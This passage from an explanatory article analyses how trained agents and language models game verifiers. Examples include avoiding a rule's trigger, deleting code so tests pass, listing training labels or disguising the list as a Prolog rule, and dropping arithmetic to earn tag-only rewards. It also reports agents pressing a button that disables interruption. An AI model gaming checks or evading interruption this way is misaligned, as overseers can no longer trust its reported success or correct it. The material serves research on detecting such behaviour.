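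Tests that force the rule's trigger to appear need matched tests without it. An agent that gives every subject a plural verb would pass every test that starts with "The dogs", but it would also write "the dog bark".

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models speak up at the right moment. In one scenario, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of the car, and much later says they have arrived. The model should then mention the cello. In the control conversations, the user has already dealt with the risk or changed the situation to remove it, so the model should stay silent. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the needed reminder 98.2% of the time but handled only 43.9% of the controls correctly. GPT-4o gave the reminder only 62.9% of the time but handled 82.7% of the controls correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that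 the more proactive models may have adopted a habit of always giving a reminder. Without the controls, GPT-5.2 would have seemed close to perfect.

### Was the vacuity forced or chosen?

Most passes may be vacuous because training steered the agent away from the trigger, or because the environment left it no other way to succeed. Bacchiani uses three measurements to distinguish these explanations. The main example is again the FrozenLake map, which has two equally good routes, one through "act" and one around it.

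The vacuity score, V, is the share of an agent's successful runs on which a given part of the specification made no difference. For "reset", the audit decides this with the substitution test from hardware verification:

V = 1 − P(the run fails once "reset" is impossible | the run satisfied the original specification).

In FrozenLake, the vacuity score V is the share of successful runs that never touch "act". It is undefined for an agent with no successful runs. For the agent with 1,000 sentences, 980 of the 985 accepted sentences were vacuous passes, so V is 99.5%.

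The environmental floor is the lowest V possible for a policy that satisfies the specification with at least a chosen probability. If every safe route to the goal avoided "act", the floor would be 1, and a V of 1 would not indicate a fault in the agent or its training. Bacchiani computes the floor by enumerating action sequences or by solving a linear program over the states that a policy visits. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the route through "act" and "reset" works just as well.

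The matched excess is the agent's V minus the average V of other trained policies that do about equally well. A policy counts as doing about equally well if its chance of satisfying the specification differs from the agent's by at most 0.02 and its task reward differs by at most 5% of the reward's range. A positive matched excess means that the agent exercises the clause less than comparable agents do.

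Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents 50 times with each of three kinds of reward. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future reward for every action in every situation. The task reward ignored the specification. The agent received the sparse reward at the end of a run if the whole specification held. The shaped reward added a signal at each step based on how close the run was to satisfying the specification.

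| Training reward | Mean matched excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoid "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is a reconstruction. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the 50 sparse policies had a positive excess and that one task-only policy failed the specification. If each policy always follows one route and all 149 successful policies form one comparison group, the counts in this column reproduce all three averages exactly.

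On these counts, 88% of the agents rewarded for satisfying the whole specification avoided its reset clause, compared with 57% of the agents whose reward ignored that clause. This difference fits the earlier argument about why training favors vacuous passes. Under the sparse reward, a run that crosses "act" and then misses "reset" scores nothing, so the route through "act" is risky until the agent has mastered it. Such a run still gets the task reward. Bacchiani didn't test this explanation. The shaped reward did better, but about half of the agents trained with it still never exercised the clause.

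To check that the result didn't depend on the particular settings, Bacchiani repeated the comparison with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a different learning algorithm, and other learning rates and exploration schedules.

### Results outside FrozenLake

In Taxi, a standard task about picking up and delivering a passenger, Bacchiani added a requirement to visit a maintenance location after a warning. The agents learned to deliver the passenger under all three rewards, but none ever set off the warning, so the maintenance clause was vacuous in every policy. Bacchiani concludes that the environment determined the clause's role. The evidence is that all the policies agreed, but with only five per reward, we can't rule out that 45% of further training runs with the same reward would exercise the clause.

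In OfficeWorld, where an agent delivers coffee and mail, the rule against touching decorations was vacuous for every agent because there was a free route around them. The agents could also collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and each order went unused in roughly half of the policies. This variation didn't depend on the reward.

A simulated water tank gave the opposite result from Taxi. The tank's rules require the controller to stay in a new mode for a while after each switch. The tank forces the controller to switch, so the agents trained with sparse and shaped rewards exercised those rules on every successful run.

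In some comparisons, agents failed the specification, so the question of vacuous satisfaction did not arise. In a 9-by-9 grid where the agent must visit several colors, all 28 training runs with the shaped reward produced a policy that satisfied the specification, but none of the 28 with the task reward or the 28 with the sparse reward did, even with a million or more episodes. In Safe Interruptibility, another of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the task reward favors pressing a button that disables the interruption mechanism, and 47 of 50 agents trained only on that reward pressed it. Bacchiani reports these cases separately because an agent that breaks the specification needs a different remedy from one that satisfies it vacuously.

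### Why weakening a clause and retraining can show nothing

To find out whether a clause influenced training at all, a tester could also weaken the clause, train a new agent, and compare it with the original. This test can fail, for the reason given in Bacchiani's Theorem 1.

If every run that satisfies a strong specification also satisfies a weaker one, then any policy that satisfies the strong one with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1. A reward for satisfying a specification is highest when the probability is 1, so such a policy is optimal for both.

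In the toy language, the weaker specification could be a checker without the plural rule. The all-singular agent gets a perfect score from both checkers, so training with each checker could produce an all-singular agent. A tester who saw no difference between the two agents might wrongly conclude that the plural rule can never affect training.

The theorem covers Bacchiani's shaped reward too. That reward adds the change in a quantity Φ at every step, and the changes add up to

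(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀.

The starting value Φ₀ doesn't depend on the policy. The final value Φ_H is the same for all runs that satisfy the specification and lower by a fixed amount for all runs that don't. The expected shaped reward is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the probability of satisfaction, so it has the same optimal policies as the sparse reward.

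Bacchiani adds that a difference between the two agents may reflect only how the learner broke a tie. That is right for a single pair of training runs, but a consistent difference over many runs can be a real effect of the reward on the path of learning. The sparse and shaped rewards in FrozenLake also have the same optimal policies, yet they led to clearly different behavior over 50 runs each. The theorem mainly undermines the opposite inference, that no difference between the agents means no influence.

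A test that weakens a clause can be flawed before any training begins. Without training any agents, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications from two reinforcement-learning projects and found 4,526 places where part of a formula could be weakened. Only 631 of them (14%) passed a screen for problems such as the weakening reducing the formula to a constant. The most common problem, in 3,482 places, was that weakening a different part gave the same formula, so an experimenter couldn't tell which part had mattered. Failing the screen doesn't show that a part is vacuous, only that weakening it is a poor way to find out.

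A control experiment showed that a better comparison can detect an objective's influence on behavior. On the same FrozenLake map, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to reach the goal through "act" and 50 to reach it without touching "act". Neither objective implies the other, both are achievable, and both allow the same task reward. Every agent learned its assigned objective. The statistical distance between the states the two groups visited was 0.618, while chance variation between training runs would rarely produce a distance above 0.026. A large difference was almost guaranteed because the two objectives demand opposite behavior. The experiment does not show how much the original reset clause had shaped training.

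All these agents were tabular learners in worlds small enough for exact calculation. Only FrozenLake gave a clear case of vacuity that depended on the reward and that the agents could have avoided. In larger systems, a tester would have to estimate both the vacuity score and the environmental floor. The score is easy to estimate from sampled outputs. The floor is harder in general, because it depends on every policy the agent might have had. For many rules about text, however, the floor is obvious, because nothing prevents a language model from, for example, writing a plural noun.

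### Is it fair to force the trigger?

When an agent is more vacuous than its peers, Bacchiani advises developers to add tests that force the trigger. A developer might object that it is unfair to judge an agent on plurals if it never writes them.

The objection is sound if the claim is only about what the agent does when left alone. A bank whose agent never transfers money may only need to know that unconfirmed transfers are rare, and ordinary outputs can show that. But if the claim is that the agent has learned the rule, ordinary outputs without the trigger are no evidence for it. The agent also may not always control the trigger, because a user can choose the subject, for example by asking about the neighbor's dogs.

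Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested whether simulated robots could take over partway through a task, as a self-driving system might take over from a human in the middle of a drive. They started each agent in a state that another trained agent had reached. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, fell 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own states and 81.6% of the time when they continued from other PPO agents' states. Unfamiliar starts don't guarantee failure, though. The same comparison gave 1.0% and 3.5% on a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over.

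A forced test can still be unfair, because a robot that is already falling, for example, may have no way to recover. Lan and colleagues therefore took starting states only from successful runs. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes a related distinction among states an agent reaches under its own policy, other states it could reach, and states it could never reach. Poor performance in an impossible state would be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in use. But the agents in that study made poor decisions even in states that differed only slightly from their usual ones.

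*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that work among people, says a failure should count only if the agent actually faced the situation, could have done the right thing, and could have found out what was expected. In one task, an agent at a television station must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager approves it in writing. The rule is in the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed one of three runs and made the offer too early in the other two. Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events don't happen as planned, whether the agent passed or failed. This also removes passes that the agent got because the situation never arose.

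An agent can fail even a fair test for reasons unrelated to the rule. The Humanoid agents fell because they were in unfamiliar postures. Similarly, an agent that has never written "children" might choose the wrong verb merely because the word is new to it. The tester can check by including singular nouns that the agent has used just as rarely. If the agent gets the verb right after those nouns but wrong after "children", the unfamiliar word isn't the problem, and the agent probably hasn't learned plural agreement.

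## What do held-out and renamed tests reveal?

An agent that always writes "the children run" may have learned that plural nouns take plural verbs, or only that "children" goes with "run". To tell which, the tester needs to try a plural noun that never earned the agent a reward. This is a held-out test, which uses inputs, constraints or checks that gave no reward during training.

New inputs expose memorized answers. But if the original checker scores the agent's new answers, it can again pass the kinds of answers it wrongly accepted in training.

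### A private code for 64 objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two neural networks to play a guessing game. Each object had a color, a shape and a style, with four possibilities for each, making 64 objects. The answerer saw the object, and the questioner had to name two of its attributes, such as color and shape, without seeing it. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guessed. Both agents earned 1 if both attributes were right and −10 otherwise. The symbols had no meaning at the start, so the agents had to invent a language.

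Kottur and colleagues trained agents on 80% of the objects, and the agents learned to play perfectly. The researchers then tested them on the other 20%, in three versions of the game.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Success on training objects | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
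| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

In the first version, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, so it had no symbols for an object it hadn't seen. In the second version, which had fewer symbols, the questioner told the answerer which attributes it needed, but the answerer still used each pair of symbols as a code for a pair of attributes. Single symbols acquired their own meanings only in the third version. For example, when the questioner asked about color, the same symbol always meant blue. The agents could then often describe combinations of attributes they had never seen.

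Training reward was near its maximum in all three versions, so it did not reveal these differences. Kottur and colleagues note that a language with separate meanings was always one of the best policies, but the agents tended to find others that worked equally well. The reward stayed the same throughout, so the different outcomes came from changes to the vocabulary size and the answerer's memory.

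The test was small. The percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which would be 13 unseen objects with six tasks each. Even in the best version, the agents got about a quarter of the cases wrong, apparently because the answerer often answered the right question with the wrong attribute value.

### New constraints for language models

IFBench applies the same idea to written constraints. None of its constraints appears in IFEval or among the 29 that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training. In 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while much stronger ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints.

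The gap alone is weak evidence for that. IFBench's constraints were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so a model that had seen neither benchmark would probably also do worse on IFBench.

In one experiment, the same Tülu 3 model was trained on the same prompts with two methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). When training started from an earlier version of the model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. Most of GRPO's advantage over DPO was therefore on constraints the model had practiced.

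Another experiment kept the constraints and changed only their numbers. For example, the model was trained with sentence limits from 20 to 40 and tested with limits from 1 to 20. Models trained this way did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained with the test's numbers. If they had fully learned what "at most N sentences" requires, the value of N should have mattered less. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

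Pyatkin and colleagues also found several things that helped with new constraints:

- Putting several constraints in each training prompt helped. Up to five or six worked best, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- A larger and more varied set of training constraints helped, whereas adding more of IFEval's own constraints mainly raised the IFEval score.
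- Starting from a base model that wrote out its reasoning gave higher IFBench scores than starting from an instruction-tuned model. For Qwen2.5 the scores were 53.7 and 45.9, although the two did about equally well on IFEval. The base-model runs used a special template that encouraged reasoning, so the starting point may not deserve the credit.

These gains are real improvements in meeting constraints absent from the model's training. But the Qwen2.5 base model that reached 53.7 scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, the test of ordinary requests, and 15.3 on grade-school mathematics. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute these low scores to the model's lack of any other post-training. IFBench can't detect this kind of weakness, just as it didn't detect the thin answers that Yoon and colleagues measured.

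### Patches that delete the problem

If the agent's output is a program, a tester can run new tests on it without running the agent again. Researchers in automatic program repair did this in 2015, and the results were embarrassing for the field.

GenProg, the tool whose repair of a sorting program returned an empty list, was well known for its reported repairs of 55 out of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that for 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch produced the right outputs even on the tests GenProg had used. Some of those tests checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which normally signals success. GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 defects.

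Of 110 patches that produced the right outputs on the given tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing a line or block of code or by inserting an early return or exit. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired three of them. GenProg found passing patches for 18 defects and correctly repaired two.

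Deleting a feature is a little like dropping plural nouns, because code that never runs can't produce a wrong result. But users still need the feature, and a test that exercises it will expose the patch. Qi and colleagues had such a test for every incorrect patch. When they reran GenProg with these tests included, it found no patches. It may have been unable to construct the correct patches, or it may have had too little guidance to find them. Most of the defects came with only one failing test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than the original program.

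Extra tests can thus reject a bad repair without leading the search to a good one. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly found, on 224 bugs, that automatically generated tests often changed the patch but rarely turned an incorrect patch into a correct one.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the problem with two independent sets of tests for faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' programming course. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment. A tool generated most of the other set from a correct solution, with the goal of running every branch of that solution's code. The repair tools were given only the instructor's tests.

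Among patches that passed all of the instructor's tests, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for a second tool, TrpAutoRepair. Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix something.

The students also overfitted, although a grading system told them only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, not what the tests were. Neither repair tool overfitted significantly less than they did. Failing a held-out test therefore shows that a program is wrong, but not that its author set out to game the original tests, since a student who misread the assignment would fail too.

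Held-out checks can also test a machine-written proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) withholds the intermediate steps of a reference proof from the model, then inserts them into the model's program as extra claims for the verifier to check.

### Which trains go east?

When the answer is a logical rule, a tester can make a new test with almost no work by renaming the objects. New tests for a program usually take some work.

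The tasks in this case come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task gives the model descriptions of several trains, with details such as the color and length of each car, and says whether each train goes east or west. A hidden rule determined the directions. The model has to write a rule in the logic programming language Prolog that separates the two groups, and the prompt asks for the shortest one that works.

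Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate the problem with two trains. Train0 has a red car and goes east. Train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

In words, a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. But a model could also answer

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

The list only repeats the labels from the prompt. A simple verifier runs the answer and compares the direction it assigns to each train with the given direction. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. The list passes, but the task was to find a rule, so the verifier has accepted a wrong answer.

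Testing the model on new tasks wouldn't reveal whether it is copying labels, because it can copy the labels of unseen trains just as easily. SLR-Bench already uses different rules and trains for training and testing.

The isomorphic test renames the objects instead. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2. The names of the colors and of the relations between trains and cars stay the same. The tester checks the model's original answer against the renamed task. The rule about red cars still gives the correct direction for t1, east, because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it assigns no direction to t1. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second. The tester needs only the answer, so the method also works on closed models.

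Lists came in two forms. GPT-5 mini once wrote a plain one, from eastbound(train0) to eastbound(train9). GPT-5 disguised a list as a rule:

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); … ; has_car(T, car10_1).

The semicolons mean "or". Each car belongs to a particular train, so naming the cars is another way of naming the trains. Helff and colleagues suspect that training pressure led the model to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asks for a rule that begins "eastbound(Train) :-", and the disguised list has that form while the plain one doesn't. Either way, a verifier that rejected answers in the wrong form would still accept the disguised list.

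### Who lists the trains?

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, split evenly across four tiers of difficulty. The table shows how many answers were shortcuts and how often the model found a real rule in the hardest tier.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Real rules found, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
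| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

A verifier that counted shortcuts as correct would have ranked GPT-5 nano above GPT-5. On the hard tier, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%. Over all 1,000 tasks, they would have scored 84% and 82%, whereas the isomorphic test gives them 47% and 82%.

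Shortcuts became more common as tasks got harder, which makes sense because a model that has found the real rule can solve the task without listing the trains. But difficulty doesn't explain why only some models list them. GPT-5 failed to find a rule in about 125 hard tasks and listed the trains in only one of them. GPT-4o almost never found a rule on hard tasks and never listed the trains.

GPT-5 mini used 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding shortcuts. Most of it was still useful, because the share of tasks in which the model found a real rule also rose, from 55% to 80%.

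The pattern doesn't hold for every model. The group's newer results, on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, list 4 shortcuts for the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. The corresponding counts for GPT-5 nano are 70, 368 and 325.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the shortcuts?

Helff and colleagues say that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their best evidence is a controlled experiment. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The only difference was the verifier that determined the reward. One copy was trained with the extensional verifier and the other with an isomorphic verifier, which renames the objects before it checks the answer.

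Both verifiers scored both copies throughout training, with a maximum score of 10. For the copy trained on the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, roughly 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. For the copy trained on the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

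This is good evidence that rewarding lists can teach a model to write them. Nobody had to plant the shortcut, unlike in the digit task, where Moya and colleagues added hints. But the evidence comes from one pair of runs on one fairly small model.

The comparison between released models is much weaker evidence. RLVR can't be enough to produce shortcuts, because both OLMo-3 models in the evaluation, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had none, and *Olmo 3* documents that RLVR was the last stage of their training. The 7-billion-parameter result is especially useful because the controlled experiment started from the same family's checkpoint just before that stage. The model listed no trains in 1,000 tasks after the standard RLVR training, but often did so after training with a verifier that accepted lists. What the verifier accepts therefore seems to matter more than whether the model had RLVR.

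OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer RLVR stage than OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues think this suggests that shortcuts emerge with further training. They may be right, but 13 in 1,000 is still a low rate.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training, so Helff and colleagues mark the training methods of its models as presumed. They classify the three Ministral 3 models, which produced no shortcuts, as reasoning models without RLVR. But according to *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning versions were trained with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Their training followed the recipe in *Magistral* (2025), which is RLVR by the usual definition because a program compares mathematical answers with known ones and runs code against tests.

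If the Ministral models move to the other column, no reasoning model without RLVR remains in the comparison. The models without shortcuts would then include five with RLVR, and all those without RLVR would be conventional chat models. One could no longer tell whether the difference between GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o came from RLVR or from long reasoning. (Roughly half of the Ministral answers were also invalid Prolog, which left fewer chances for a list to pass.)

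Nearly all the shortcuts on the leaderboard came from OpenAI's models, including the open-weight ones. As of July 2026, these models had produced 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts across the leaderboard's 56 entries, some of which were the same model at different levels of effort. GPT-5 nano alone produced 763, and o3 mini another 140. Most other reasoning models had three or fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had none and did almost as well as GPT-5 at finding real rules (80.8% versus 81.8%). GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and the two larger Qwen-3.5 models also had none.

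OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 Mini also had none, so the problem may already have gone away in OpenAI's models. Something in how OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models could explain why the problem was concentrated in them, but outsiders can't check this. In describing its testing tool, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, AIML-TUDA attributes the habit only to "some LLMs", which fits this evidence better than a claim about RLVR models in general.

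### What a renamed or held-out test can miss

Renaming catches answers that depend on the names of particular objects, but not answers that identify the same objects by their attributes. Suppose a model writes that a train goes east if it has a short red car with a railing, or a long blue car with full walls, and so on, with one description for each eastbound train. This is still a list, but it contains no names, so it passes both checks and counts as a real rule. To catch it, a tester could label new trains with the hidden rule and run the model's answer on them. The descriptions would miss many of the new eastbound trains.

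The all-singular agent would pass as well. If "the dog barks" becomes "the cat barks", the verb is still right.

New prompts might not help either. Suppose 1 in 500 training prompts calls for a plural noun, and the tester draws 200 held-out prompts from the same source. The chance that none of them calls for a plural is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. The held-out set usually has the same gap as the training set, so the agent gets a second perfect score.

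| Fault | A test that catches it | A test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have a private code for each training object | unseen combinations of attributes | more games with the training objects |
| The model follows only the kinds of constraint it practiced | new kinds of constraint | new requests with the practiced constraints |
| A patch passes the given tests by deleting a feature | independent tests that use the feature | the given tests |
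| The answer lists the trains by name | renaming the trains and cars | new tasks with an extensional verifier |
| The answer lists the trains by description | new trains labeled by the hidden rule | renaming the trains and cars |
| The response meets the constraint and ignores the request | a judge that sees the request | new constraints with a checker that ignores the request |
| The agent never triggers the rule | a trigger count, then forced triggers | renaming, or new inputs from the same source |

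## What does a high verifier score measure?

A verifier score measures the probability that the verifier accepts an agent's output. An agent that writes only singular sentences can score 100%, and so can one that has mastered plural agreement. Any further conclusion about the agent depends on which outputs the verifier accepts, and the score doesn't measure that.

A score from a verifier that accepts everything is worthless because every agent gets 100%, whereas a verifier that accepts only correct proofs of hard theorems leaves an agent few ways to score well without being able to prove them. Most verifiers fall between these extremes, and small details can change the score a great deal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR. In one study, auditors rewrote the reference answers to mathematics problems in mathematically identical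 forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2. Four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. A model that gave those rewrites as its answers could therefore score as low as 54% or as high as 95%, depending on the verifier configuration, even though every answer was correct.

### From score to correctness

Let k be the share of an agent's outputs that are correct, w the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and r the share of right outputs that it rejects. Then

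score = k(1 − r) + (1 − k)w = w + (1 − w − r)k.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The formula gives the scores three imaginary agents would get.

| Share of answers correct | Score from the rule-based verifier | Score from the language model |
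|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 89.6% | 83.8% |

An experimenter who knows w and r can work backward from the score:

k = (score − w)/(1 − w − r).

This works only if the error rates stay the same as the agent changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Once w reaches 1 and r is 0, the factor 1 − w − r is zero, and an agent scores 100% whatever its k.

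The formula also stops at correctness. For the all-singular agent, k is 100%, which reveals nothing about its conditional compliance.

### Three languages with the same training record

Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of data from a training run can guarantee that an experimenter will find the incorrect outputs the verifier accepted. The training record they consider contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only independent information about which outputs are correct.

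The toy language is enough to show how the proofs work. The checker recognizes plurals by a final "s", so it treats "children" as singular and accepts both "the children run" and "the children runs". We can imagine three versions of the language.

| Version | "the children run" | "the children runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | correct | wrong |
| Relaxed | correct | correct |
| Reversed | wrong | correct |

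The checker returns the same verdicts in all three.

Proposition 4.1 is about detecting that accepted errors exist. Suppose an experimenter trains an agent once in the standard language and once in the relaxed one, with the same starting parameters and random draws. The records of the two runs match before training begins. If they match up to some step, the agent gets the same prompt, writes the same output, receives the same verdict and makes the same update in both runs, so the records also match after the next step and, by induction, never differ.

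A monitor that searches the record for accepted errors must therefore give the same result in both languages. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the relaxed language, which has no accepted errors. If it doesn't, it misses the errors in the standard language. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the monitor's chance of catching the errors in the standard language equals its chance of a false alarm in the relaxed one.

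Proposition 4.2 is about identifying the errors. Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong rules out the relaxed language but not the reversed one, whose record is also identical to the standard one. The monitor therefore gives "the children runs" the same label in the standard and reversed languages, and that label is wrong in one of them. If the monitor chooses the label at random, its error probabilities in the two languages add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

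Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee of making the errors rarer without knowing which outputs they are. Suppose a controller uses the record to adjust each update, and must lower the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct outputs. In the standard language, it must make "the children runs" less likely and keep "the children run" at least as likely. In the reversed language, the two sentences swap roles. Since the records are identical, the controller makes the same adjustment in both languages and fails in at least one. A KL penalty is a controller of this kind, because it depends only on the current policy and the starting one.

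These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible answer key. As Moya and colleagues point out, a monitor can still succeed on a particular task, and knowledge of the task may exclude the competing keys. An English speaker, for example, can discard the relaxed and reversed versions immediately. Renaming the trains in SLR-Bench works for a similar reason. The tester knows that a train's name has nothing to do with its direction, so a list of names can't be the intended rule.

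Monitors can detect cheating well in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. The judge presumably succeeded because it had learned what real solutions look like.

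### Why a missing trigger is easier to detect

These limits don't appear to apply to vacuous passes, though this is an inference from the proofs and Moya and colleagues don't state it. The proofs change which outputs count as correct, but not the outputs themselves. Whether a sentence contains a plural noun doesn't depend on the answer key, so the trigger count is the same in all three languages. Anyone who knows the rule can count its triggers in the record.

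A tester can't tell from the outputs alone what the agent would do with a plural noun. But the record also includes the policy's parameters, so the tester can run the agent, have it continue "The dogs", and pass the result to the original verifier. If the verifier is reliable on plural sentences, the tester needs no other source of correct answers to find out that the agent had satisfied the verifier vacuously.

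Collecting more outputs and verdicts from the same checker doesn't help with errors it accepts, such as "the children runs". For the checker to reject that phrase, someone has to add the fact that "children" is plural. The trigger count needs the same fact if the counter also treats "children" as singular.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

So far, reward hacking has meant that reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that a policy π earns under them. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

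J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the verifier's reward and J₂ measures what the experimenter wants, changing the agent's policy from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but which earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. Switching from the second plan to the first raises the robot's reward but lowers the value to the owner, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the robot also earned 1 for the bedroom, the pair would be unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

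The problem returns when policies can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The attic robot scores 1 and the other averages 0.5, but their work is worth 1 and an average of 1.5 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all randomized policies only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

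Nearly every imperfect verifier is hackable by this definition, which limits the definition's usefulness to experimenters. A hackable verifier ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, as Skalse and colleagues note.

Whether the all-singular agent counts as a reward hacker depends on the choice of J₂. If the experimenter only wants grammatical sentences, a faultless checker rewards exactly that, and the agent isn't hacking it. But suppose J₂ is the share of outputs that are correct plural sentences. An agent that writes 500 singular sentences, all correct, and 500 plural sentences, 485 of them correct, scores 98.5% with the checker and 48.5% on J₂. The all-singular agent scores 100% with the checker and 0% on J₂, so the checker is hackable under this choice of J₂.

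### A model that learned the tags and lost the arithmetic

A small experiment posted online in 2026 produced such a pair of policies. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between two tags. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the tags were present.

| Training step | Responses with the tags | Correct answers |
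|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
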